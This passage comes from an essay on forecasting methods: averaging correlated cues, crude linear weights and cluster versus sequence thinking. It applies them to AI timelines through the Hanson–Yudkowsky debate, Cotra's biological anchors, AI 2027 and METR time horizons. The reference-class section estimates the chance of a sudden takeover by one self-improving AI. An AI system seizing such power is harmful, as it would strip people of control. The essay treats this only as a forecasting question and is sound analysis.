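Variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't change. More cues remove the part of the error that is peculiar to each cue and leave the part that they share. With a typical error of 10 points per cue, the results are:

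| Forecast | Variance of the error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent cues | 10 | 3.2 |
| Ten cues, r = 0.5 | 55 | 7.4 |
| Any number of cues, r = 0.5 | at least 50 | at least 7.1 |
| One deep model | 36 | 6.0 |

Ten cues beat the deep model when their errors are independent, but lose to it when the correlation between their errors exceeds about 0.29. Three independent cues are enough to beat it, with an error of 5.8. At a correlation of 0.36 or more, no number of cues is enough. So the choice of method depends at least as much on how far the cues share their errors as on how many there are.

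The formula assumes that the cues share no bias. If every cue favours the government by 5 points, perhaps because all the information comes from a government-controlled press, the average does too. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so for ten otherwise independent cues it rises from 10 to 35, and the typical error rises from 3.2 to 5.9. A forecaster with a long record could spot a constant bias and subtract it, but this would not work for correlated errors, which push all the cues up on one question and down on the next.

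### The risk of choosing the wrong model

Before relying on a deep model, a forecaster has to choose one, and the hedgehogs in Tetlock's study chose very different theories. Suppose that the right model errs by 2 points and a wrong one by 15, and that she has a probability p of having picked the right one. Relying on it beats the ten correlated cues if

p × 2² + (1 − p) × 15² < 55

which requires p to be more than 170/221, or about 77%. Against ten independent cues, whose mean squared error is 10, she would need to be right more than 97% of the time.

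When Tetlock's experts were 90% confident of an event, it happened only about 70% of the time. If people overrate their theories as much as their forecasts, a theory that someone feels 90% sure of has about a 70% chance of being right. That is below the 77% threshold, so she should use the cues.

Squaring the errors makes the test harder for the deep model, because it counts an error of 15 as more than fifty times as bad as an error of 2. If the harm is proportional to the error, and all the errors follow the same bell-shaped pattern, the threshold falls to about 58%. A hedgehog who wants to be very close when she is right, and can survive a bad miss, has a reason to gamble that someone planning for the worst lacks.

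### Adding up cues with crude weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed evidence that the weights used to average cues matter surprisingly little, so choosing them may not require an expert's understanding of the subject. A linear model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. In what Dawes calls a proper model, a statistical method such as regression finds the weights that best fit past cases. In an improper model, the weights are chosen some other way. They can all be equal, or even random, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. The analyst first has to put the cues on a common scale, since adding a test score of 680 to a grade average of 3.7 would make no sense.

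Dawes and a colleague had compared several ways of combining the same cues in five studies. The figures are correlations between the predictions and what actually happened:

| What people had to predict | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
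| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time. In the fourth study, the judges were the committee that had admitted the students to a graduate course, and the equal weights went to three numbers: a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college. (The committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, so it is a shaky figure.)

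The "models of the judges" are linear models that imitate each judge's own predictions. They did better than the judges mostly because they were consistent. Researchers at first also credited the judges' expertise, but models with random weights did about as well on the whole, so the judges' weights can't have contained much of it. The importance of consistency fits the later finding that good and bad groups of forecasters differ most in random error.

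Crude weights work because different sets of weights give similar answers. Take two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. One analyst predicts with X + 2Y and another with 2X + Y. The covariance of their totals is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and each total has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, so their predictions have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.80, even though the analysts disagree about which cue matters more. If the cues were positively correlated, the predictions would be even closer.

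Regression improves on equal weights only when there are enough past cases to estimate the weights well. Dawes puts the minimum at 15 or 20 cases for each cue. The study of patients had 861 cases and 11 cues, about 78 cases per cue, and regression predicted much better. The studies of grades had 90 students and ten cues, or nine students per cue, and equal weights predicted better. A political forecaster with ten cues would need 150 to 200 comparable elections or coups, and will rarely have that many.

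Experts are still needed to choose the cues and to know which way each one points. Dawes thinks people are good at this but bad at combining the cues. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

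Linear models also need each cue to predict in the same direction whatever the values of the other cues. In the case Milton Friedman foresaw, high inflation stopped predicting low unemployment, and someone still adding up the old cues would have kept treating it as a sign of low unemployment. No choice of positive weights would have corrected this, because the cue was being counted in the wrong direction.

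In one of Dawes's examples, a single cue predicted better than several combined. Forty-three loan officers from small and large banks used five financial ratios they had requested to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, and linear models classified about 78% correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. A strong cue can predict better alone than in a combination that dilutes it. The argument for hedgehogs is similar, although a financial ratio is hardly a deep model.

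### Averaging one person's guesses

A fox who weighs several cues is averaging one person's estimates, all influenced by the same memories and assumptions. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested how much this kind of averaging helps. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century, and then unexpectedly asked them to do it again. In the second round, 51 students just made another estimate. Herzog and Hertwig showed the other 50 their first answers and told them to assume each one was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new estimate. They then averaged each student's two answers and, for comparison, averaged each student's first answer with another student's.

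| Second estimate | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Pairs with the true date between them |
|---|---|---|
| Same student, simply repeated | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| Same student, arguing against the first | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another student | 7.1 | 17.6% |

The gains come from pairs of guesses with the true date between them, and the last column shows how common these were. If an event happened in 1700 and a student guesses 1750 and then 1770, the average is no better than picking one of the two guesses at random. If the second guess is 1620, the average is 1685, much closer than either guess. The second guess can be considerably worse than the first and still help. With a first guess of 1750, any second guess between 1550 and 1750 makes the average more accurate than the first guess alone. If the guesses had been independent and equally likely to be too early or too late, half of all pairs would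 have had the true date between them. Even when the two guesses came from different students, only 17.6% of pairs did, so their errors must have been strongly correlated.

The first estimates were wrong by about 131 years, so arguing against oneself reduced the error by roughly five years. It made 36 of the 50 students more accurate and 12 less accurate. The contrast with simple repetition may also be partly due to how Herzog and Hertwig measured gains. They took each student's median gain over the 40 questions, and a student who repeats the same date on more than half of them has a median gain of zero, regardless of the other answers. Students who were free to repeat their first date may often have done so.

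Vul and Pashler (2008) used a delay in place of instructions. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) report that when people waited before answering a general-knowledge question a second time, their errors were more independent and averaging their two answers helped more, presumably because they had forgotten some of the reasoning behind their first answer. The basic effect seems solid, since Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite eight studies in support of it, the oldest from 1932.

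These gains are small beside the fall in error from 10 to 3.2 that ten independent cues would bring. If a fox's advantage comes from averaging, the fox must be finding evidence whose errors differ from those of the evidence it already has, not merely thinking twice. Character might matter here after all, because a person who dislikes ambiguity has less desire to look for reasons to doubt a first answer. But an instruction or a delay can make anyone do some of that searching.

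### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Dawes's judges had the same few kinds of numbers for each case. Many decisions instead depend on arguments, which can't be put on a common scale. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted two ways of handling them in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives and weighs the conclusions they reach from each. Karnofsky notes the overlap with Tetlock's hedgehogs and foxes, but his terms describe ways of making a decision, and the same person can use both.

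His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one whose research slightly improves the odds that humans will one day settle in space. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then discounts for uncertainty. The vaccination estimate loses half its value twice, leaving a quarter. The space estimate loses 95%, then 75%, then 80%, then another 95%, leaving one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination estimate, which it could easily be if the calculation includes billions of future lives.

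A cluster thinker would count that result as one point in the space charity's favour, but she would not let it settle the matter, because the estimate is so uncertain. The vaccination charity seems better run, experts prefer it, and charities of its kind have a good record. She trusts each of these cues more than the estimate, so she gives to the vaccination charity. In cluster thinking, an argument's reliability limits how much weight it can have, however large the claimed benefit.

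Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that one bad step can ruin the conclusion. If ten things must all happen for a plan to work and each has an 80% chance, the plan has about an 11% chance of working. If the planner forgot an eleventh condition with a 10% chance, the true figure is about 1%. Such mistakes tend to make the estimate too high, because a forgotten condition can only make success less likely. The success rate of similar plans already reflects forgotten conditions, so a forecaster who uses it doesn't have to name them.

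The most familiar complaint about cluster thinking is that the ceiling makes people ignore scale. In the comments on the GiveWell post, Robert Wiblin imagines a cluster thinker who gives the space charity full marks for potential impact, decides against it anyway, and then learns that the universe is vastly larger than anyone had thought. Her decision stays the same because the score was already at its maximum. Wiblin suspects that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes, but make them when the most is at stake. Karnofsky replied that ignoring the discovery could be rational. The ceiling makes sense if uncertainty grows with the size of a claim, as it often does with speculative arguments, but a large claim with good evidence should be able to outweigh the other considerations.

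Karnofsky himself thinks the world has too little sequence thinking. He considers it better for generating new ideas and for understanding a subject deeply enough to make predictions in unfamiliar conditions. In his experience, sequence thinkers start out naive about a subject but eventually understand it best, while cluster thinkers have sensible views from the start but improve less with study. Tetlock's hedgehogs showed almost the reverse pattern, forecasting worse in their own fields than outside them. Karnofsky's observation is only an impression, but it is compatible with Tetlock's finding if his sequence thinkers kept testing their models, as he recommends and as hedgehogs seldom did.

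### Many weak arguments, and the same argument many times

Karnofsky credits a closely related idea to Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell employee, who in 2013 contrasted many weak arguments with one relatively strong one. Sinick came to favour the weak arguments, and Bayes' rule shows how they can combine into strong evidence. Suppose each of six findings is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at even odds should be only 67% sure after the first finding. If the findings are independent, the odds double each time and reach 64 to 1 after all six, a probability of more than 98%. A single argument would have to be very strong to justify that much confidence.

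But if the six findings are all versions of one finding, the right answer is still 67%. An investor in American mortgages in 2006 could have counted rising house prices, few defaults, high credit ratings and the confidence of other investors as four separate reasons to invest, though each depended on house prices continuing to rise. Such double-counting is probably the most serious weakness of the approach, because a list of arguments doesn't show which ones share a source.

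Owen Cotton-Barratt raised the same problem in the comments on Karnofsky's post. Suppose model A gives an estimate of 20 and model B gives 60, for an average of 40. Adding a slight variation on A that gives 22 lowers the average to 34, although hardly anyone would say they had learned much. Karnofsky conceded that his simplified model assumed independence and so exaggerated how much each extra model adds.

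When the correlations between the models' errors are known, statistics can correct for them. Another commenter, Colin Rust, gave a general formula for the weights that minimize the error of a combined estimate. If the three models are equally accurate, the errors of A and its variation have a correlation of 0.9, and B's errors are unrelated to either, A and its variation get 26% of the weight each and B gets 49%. The combined estimate is 40 again. But ten cues have 45 correlations to estimate, and Dawes's results show how bad weights can be when they are estimated from too few cases. A forecaster without enough data has to judge how much the cues overlap by tracing each one back to its source.

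People who weigh arguments by judgment can also choose the weights to suit the conclusion they want. Weak arguments are easy to find for almost any position. Nick Beckstead, also commenting on the GiveWell post, worried about his own temptation to answer a good objection by saying that he still had nine other arguments. If someone refutes each argument in turn and the conclusion never changes, the conclusion did not depend on those arguments. Beckstead suggested re-examining the remaining arguments whenever someone refutes one. Fixing the weights in advance is a stronger safeguard, and Dawes's results suggest that equal weights would reduce accuracy only slightly. The forecaster could still cheat by choosing which cues to include.

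Sequence thinkers can also reach the answer they like by adjusting the important numbers in a long calculation when those numbers are guesses. But Karnofsky thinks a critic can at least challenge these guesses one at a time, because they are written down.

### What should not go into an average

Some models conflict in a way that averaging can't resolve. Beckstead gave an example using a formula from Karnofsky that weights each estimate by one over its variance. One estimate of an action's value is 1,000 with a typical error of 10, and another is 10,000 with a typical error of 100. The formula gives 1,089, which is almost nine typical errors from the first estimate and 89 from the second, so it is practically impossible according to both models. Karnofsky defended the result, but Cotton-Barratt argued more persuasively that when two confident models disagree that much, at least one is badly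 wrong, and a forecaster should try to find out which before combining them.

A proof, or a law that has passed many tests, is a clearer case. Astronomers can calculate the time of an eclipse very accurately, and averaging their result with a hunch would not improve it. If a law errs by 0.1 and the ten correlated cues from the earlier example err by 7.4, giving the cues just 10% of the weight would raise the error to about 0.75. Karnofsky agrees that in some areas of science and engineering, one chain of reasoning is so much more reliable than everything else that cluster thinking and sequence thinking give the same answer.

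Even a sound law can mislead someone who applies it under false assumptions. In the 1860s the physicist Lord Kelvin used the laws of heat flow to calculate that the Earth was between 20 and 400 million years old. Geologists had various rougher reasons for thinking it older, and it is in fact about 4.5 billion years old. The laws were correct, but Kelvin wrongly assumed that heat moved through the Earth's interior as it does through solid rock. A forecaster needs to know how often a model gives the right answer in cases like the present one, which depends only partly on whether the theory behind it is true.

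### The deep model as one cue

Foxes have a good answer to much of this, which is to include the deep model in the average and give it a heavy weight. Karnofsky allows for it explicitly, since one of a cluster thinker's perspectives can be a complex model. Take the deep model with an error of 6 and the ten correlated cues with an error of 7.4, and suppose the model's errors are unrelated to those of the cues. Weighting each by one over its variance gives the model 60% and the cues 40%:

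| Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Ten correlated cues | 7.4 |
| Deep model alone | 6.0 |
| Model as one of eleven equal cues | 6.8 |
| Half model, half average of the cues | 4.8 |
| 60% model, 40% average of the cues | 4.7 |

Combining the deep model with the weak cues works better than using either alone, and giving the model roughly half the weight is nearly as good as the best split. But if the model counts as just one more cue, the combination does worse than the model alone. A fox who gives no idea much more weight than the rest therefore loses most of the value of a good theory.

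Combining also reduces the risk of choosing the wrong model. In the earlier example, a forecaster with a 77% chance of having picked the right model could expect a typical error of about 7.4 from either method. Splitting the weight equally would cut that to about 5.2. Relying entirely on her model would be better than the equal split only if she were more than about 94% sure of it.

These gains shrink as the model's errors become more correlated with the cues' errors, and at a correlation of 0.81 the cues should get no weight. The errors could easily be correlated if a forecaster's theory has already influenced which cues she noticed. Bueno de Mesquita combined the two kinds of knowledge in the other order, feeding specialists' estimates into a game-theory model. This leaves no separate forecast to correct the model if its theory of bargaining is wrong.

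### A fox and a crowd of hedgehogs

Tetlock told the statistician Nate Silver, in a remark Karnofsky quotes, that foxes often do in their heads what would otherwise take a whole group of hedgehogs. His data support the comparison up to a point, since the average forecast of all his hedgehogs was about as accurate as the average forecast of all his foxes. But a single fox falls short of a group because all her cues pass through the same mind. If she has misunderstood how a country's army works, the mistake can affect every one of them. In the Basel experiment, a student's second opinion helped only about half as much as another person's.

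Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten hedgehogs are each typically off by 15 points, about twice the 7.4 points of a fox with ten correlated cues. If the hedgehogs belong to rival schools and their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the average of their forecasts is off by 6.5 points, which beats the fox. If they all belong to the same school and the correlation is 0.8, the average is off by 13.6 points. Someone has to choose the ten hedgehogs, and a person who knows only one school, or takes only one seriously, will choose badly without noticing.

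Unlike an average of forecasts, a fox can also notice when two hedgehogs are relying on the same report and count it only once. She can see that a theory about military coups has little bearing on a central bank. After a surprise, she can work out which of her cues failed and trust it less next time. A group's average forecast changes only when its members change their minds, and after a wrong forecast, Tetlock's hedgehogs changed their views less than a fifth as much as their own stated probabilities required.

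## The argument over deep models of AI

People who forecast AI have disagreed for years about whether to trust one deep model or many weak cues. In November 2008, Robin Hanson, the economist who later called for a fair test of hedgehogs, debated the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its effects would be enormous. They disagreed most over whether a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful by improving itself. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

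Hanson started from the history of growth, which he divided into four periods:

| What was growing | Start | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Population of human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| Population of farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Industrial economy | about 1730 | 15 years (recently) |

Each kind of growth was between about 60 and 270 times faster than the one before. If the next jump is similar in size, the world economy will start to double every three to fourteen weeks. Hanson estimated a doubling time of a week to a month. He expected the change to take a few years at most, but to happen across the economy rather than inside one machine. He put the chance that the pattern would break at between a quarter and a half.

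Hanson's other main case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and that those tools would help them build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Within a few years he had lost most of his funding, and his tools had not made the team radically better even at making tools. Hanson concluded that building useful tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community, and asked why a small team building an AI should be any different.

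The comparison astonished Yudkowsky. He thought the important factor was how directly a system's output feeds back into its ability to improve. Engelbart's programmers had better tools but the same brains, whereas an AI could redesign its own mind.

### Surface similarities and causes

Yudkowsky argued in a June 2008 post that two things that look alike may work differently, so knowing how one behaves may not help anyone predict the other. *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarizes the post.

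In the debate he used the death of Socrates to show the difference. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it killed other people who drank it, or from chemistry, because a substance in hemlock stops nerves from controlling muscles. The prediction from chemistry would work even if nobody had drunk hemlock before.

Yudkowsky's example from technology was Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced that growth. He argued that if minds running a million times faster took over their work, progress should speed up, even if growth had been steady until then, though he did not claim to know by how much. He called this kind of reasoning the "weak inside view" and thought it could support only loose conclusions, and only when the arguments strongly favored one side.

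He would use other methods for other problems. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has flown one, because they understand each part precisely. For a building project or a student's essay, he recommended the outside view, which predicts an outcome from how similar cases turned out. He reserved the weak inside view for cases where the underlying causes have changed.

Hanson replied that every method leaves out some details and keeps others. A hammer's weight and volume matter to someone deciding whether to carry it, and its colour and texture matter to someone deciding whether to hang it on a wall, but neither set of features is deeper. He thought concepts should be judged by whether they suit the purpose, and he trusted those of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tried them on many cases over decades. Yudkowsky had developed his concepts of "optimization"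 largely by himself, and few others had applied them.

Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's list of transitions already contained a theory. Hanson had to assume that the same features mattered in brains, farming and industry to group them together and expect AI to join them. The criticism is fair, and four cases are few enough for one bad choice to change the forecast. But Hanson's point about testing is also valid. Yudkowsky wondered whether extrapolation or causal reasoning had done better when the two had conflicted in the past, and couldn't think of a case.

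His best historical example was the first molecule that copied itself. Nothing in the previous nine billion years would have led an observer to expect squirrels, yet he admitted he might not have foreseen them either. The example shows that extrapolation can fail completely, but not that reasoning from causes would have succeeded.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where he objected to people who cite the outside view as a reason to stop listening to arguments. He accepted the evidence that it works in ordinary planning. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. A forecaster who knows this can ignore a student's reasons why this time will be different, because the earlier essays resemble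 the new one as closely as they resemble each other.

No such barrel exists for self-improving AI, so people choose their comparisons and then argue about the choice. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis":

| Comparison | Chosen by | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Past beliefs in the coming of a new world | A contributor to the forum Less Wrong | Nothing much will happen |
| Past jumps in the rate of growth | Hanson | The whole economy will speed up |
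| The origin of life, and the start of human design | Yudkowsky | Old trends will be a very poor guide |

The outside view got its reputation from evidence like the student's essays, but the essays can't help anyone choose between the comparisons before the event makes the right one obvious.

A fox might average all three comparisons, but would still need some other way to decide which ones to include. Suppose the chance of a sudden takeover by one AI is zero on the first comparison, 1% on the second and 50% on the third, which is Yudkowsky's. The average is 17% with his comparison and 0.5% without it, so almost the whole forecast depends on whether the fox includes it.

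Hanson protested in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He considered inside and outside views a matter of degree. He said people should compare the track records of their concepts and be clear about what each one leaves out. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to stop debate, but complained that Hanson had treated further argument as a temptation to show off.

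### Predicting an event without its date

A forecaster may reasonably ask what use a theory is if it makes only loose predictions. Yudkowsky answers this most fully in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a series of imaginary conversations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. He thought people could predict that AGI would arrive eventually, since researchers keep working on it and the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible. Predicting the year is much harder. He notes that people foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945.

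His first opponent is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match that by about 2010, and AGI to follow. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but AGI did not. Yudkowsky's diagnosis can be written as a condition. AGI becomes possible at the first time t when

A(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where A is the computing power available, K is what researchers know about building minds, and R is the computing power they need with that knowledge. As knowledge grows, R falls. Moravec could plot A on a graph, but he had no measure of K and did not know R. He had put a great deal of care into the one quantity he could measure.

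Yudkowsky also compares computing power with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. They also use computation differently. The comparison is a little unfair, since more computing power lets researchers try methods that were impossible before, and more electricity alone does not. But it shows that a number from biology isn't automatically a base rate.

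Yudkowsky doesn't mention Tetlock by name in the dialogue, but he invents a character called Humbali, who says that good superforecasters would treat Moravec's date as a base rate and move their own estimates towards it. Yudkowsky replies that Humbali has misunderstood how superforecasters work, because one thing can supply a base rate for another only if the two are sufficiently similar. So he objects to people citing forecasting research to support a comparison that the research never tested.

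Humbali also argues that anyone who admits they might be wrong should spread their probabilities over more years, and therefore expect AGI later. Yudkowsky answers with the extreme case of a very widely spread forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which is a very confident claim about that period. Doubt about a model can therefore move a forecast earlier or later, and a forecaster needs a separate reason for moving it later.

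The weakest part of Yudkowsky's case is that he makes some claims about timing himself. He refuses to name a median year, but concedes that his behaviour implies one well before 2050. Another character asks how he can call a biological estimate both uninformative and too late. Yudkowsky grants that the objection has "some justice". He replies that the method gives almost no information about when AGI will arrive, and that he separately believes, from his own model, that it will come sooner than the estimate.

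A theory can be useful without predicting when things will happen if it rules out enough possibilities. *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* describes deep knowledge this way, as a means of reducing the number of hypotheses before checking details. But outsiders need some way to tell whether a theory rules out the right possibilities. A commenter on that piece complained that Yudkowsky's side of the later debates amounted to "Trust me", because Yudkowsky said others had not done the necessary work but couldn't tell them what it was.

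### Cotra's weighted comparisons

Yudkowsky's main target in 2021 was a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on when AI would transform the world. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra gave such AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Nobody could say how much computation it would take to train such a system, so Cotra estimated it from several comparisons with biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another used the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the comparisons by how plausible she found them, then estimated when AI companies could afford that much computation, given falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms.

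Cotra's report combined several estimates based on biology, which is close to what a fox would do. Yudkowsky rejected the report because he thought biology was the wrong starting point, and wrote that "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you." He also expected researchers to find a way to build AGI with less computation before they could afford the amount Cotra had estimated.

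Forecasters have since revised Cotra's date several times. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that in 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to let AI speed up AI research, which brought its median forward from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's assumptions with newer figures from the research group Epoch AI, which moved the median to 2030.

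Most of the problem lay in the model's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two or three years. Epoch estimates that the algorithms behind recent frontier systems improve threefold each year, which is a halving about every seven and a half months. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

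A simplified calculation shows why this mattered so much. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective computation of the best AI of 2020, where effective computation is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it.

| Growth in effective computation each year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|
| 3.6 times (the earlier assumption) | 22 |
| 8.3 times (only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13 |
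| 10.7 times (all of Epoch's figures) | 12 |

By contrast, a tenfold error in a biological comparison moves the date by less than two years, even at the slowest of these rates. Alexander found that the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the middle one would barely have changed the result. Cotra's averaging offset errors in the comparisons, but no weighting could correct the rate of algorithmic progress, because every comparison used the same one.

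One critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, had noticed that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, objected that Cotra had used single values for important quantities instead of ranges. With ranges, the model would have given more weight to early dates.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's reasoning was partly right too. AGI would come early if existing methods worked quickly or if somebody found better ones. Alexander thinks existing methods have worked quickly so far, but that the replacement Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. His verdict calls for caution because AGI had not arrived when he wrote, so he could only compare Cotra's date with newer forecasts, and because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with much earlier dates.

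### What people mean by "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote that scenario, had once urged forecasters to use the outside view far more. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he recommended that they stop using the phrase. It originally meant predicting from the statistics of similar cases, but he guessed that only about 20% of the uses he came across still involved such cases. People used it for several other practices, and some even classed Cotra's model as both an "outside view" and an "inside view".

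Kokotajlo objected especially to a common recipe: apply some outside-view methods, add inside-view methods if you feel expert enough, and weight everything by intuition. He wrote that this "is not Tetlock's advice", nor the lesson of the forecasting tournaments. The findings described earlier support some of the practices on his list better than others:

| Practice called an "outside view" | Support from Tetlock's research and the tournaments |
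|---|---|
| Counting how similar cases turned out | Forecasters who mentioned such cases were more accurate |
| Extending a trend | Simple trend rules beat the experts of 2005 over a few years |
| Deferring to many people | Average forecasts beat most individual ones |
| Mixing several methods by intuition | Indirect, since foxes seemed to do something similar |
| Distrusting whatever sounds strange | Indirect, since experts expected too much change |
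| Correcting for a suspected bias by feel | No direct test |

The evidence for even the better-supported practices comes from questions about elections, wars and economies, mostly over periods of five years or less. A claim that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" deserves much more weight if it rests on a set of comparable technologies with dates attached than if it rests only on a feeling that the idea sounds like science fiction.

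One reviewer of the post agreed that the phrase covers many things but thought a permanent ban went too far, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism". Another commenter still found it useful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his own. Both sides would ask a speaker which method they had used.

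### Two pictures of AI from 2025

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In its scenario, AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and each generation helps build the next one faster. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work, regulators intervene, and people adopt new tools slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

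*AI 2027* describes a broad base of evidence: trends, war games, expert comments, and its authors' experience at OpenAI and forecasting records. It was published with separate forecasts of computing power, timelines and security. An opponent could still call its authors hedgehogs, because nearly everything in the scenario depends on AI accelerating AI research. If that acceleration turns out to be weak, the timetable fails, however many trends supported its early stages. The scenario's detail also risks making it seem more probable to readers than it is. In Tetlock's Quebec exercise, vivid stories about the future raised experts' probabilities well beyond what was possible.

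Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They call it a worldview, an alternative to the one in which superintelligence is imminent. They, too, have several lines of evidence, including the slow electrification of factories and the gap between what AI can do in tests and what people use it for. But an opponent could say that they extend one analogy to everything. Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson would also apply here. Factories adopted electricity slowly because people had to redesign them, and an AI might do some of the redesigning itself.

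So each work has one organising idea, supported by several kinds of evidence, and its main conclusion depends on that idea being right. This doesn't tell us whether the writers are hedgehogs in Tetlock's sense, because he classified people by their answers to a questionnaire about their habits of mind, and one essay isn't enough to infer those answers.

### From twelve hours to a month of work

Both methods can be used to forecast when AI models will be able to complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The forecast here is for when a model will reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

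A forecaster with a single model could assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

and the date follows from how long each one takes:

| Time per doubling | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 27 months | April 2028 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while the record from 2019 to 2025 gives about seven months. Later estimates are close to four months. The newest usable measurement hardly changes the projected dates for a horizon of one month of work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach a month of work in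 about May 2027 if it doubles every four months, or about March 2028 if it doubles every seven. Both dates would be earlier if the model's true horizon was longer than 16 hours.

METR also warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The forecast therefore extends the line to horizons about ten times longer than anyone can check.

A forecaster with several cues would first ask what counts as "a month of work." Succeeding half the time is not enough for most jobs. If the horizon for 80% success is a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%, reaching a month at the higher standard would take another 2.3 doublings. That would move the projected date from May 2027 to February 2028, or from April 2028 to August 2029. Alexander also notes that METR's measure doesn't match real work perfectly, since real work is less tidy than a test. A model could pass the 167-hour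 mark and still be unable to replace an employee for a month.

She would then look at what has been driving the trend. If computing budgets stop growing so fast, doublings may take longer. With two more doublings at four months each and the rest at eight, a model would reach the original 50% mark in December 2027. She might also allow for the possibility that progress stalls. With invented weights, her forecast for that mark could be:

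| Possibility | Weight | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings every four months | 40% | May 2027 |
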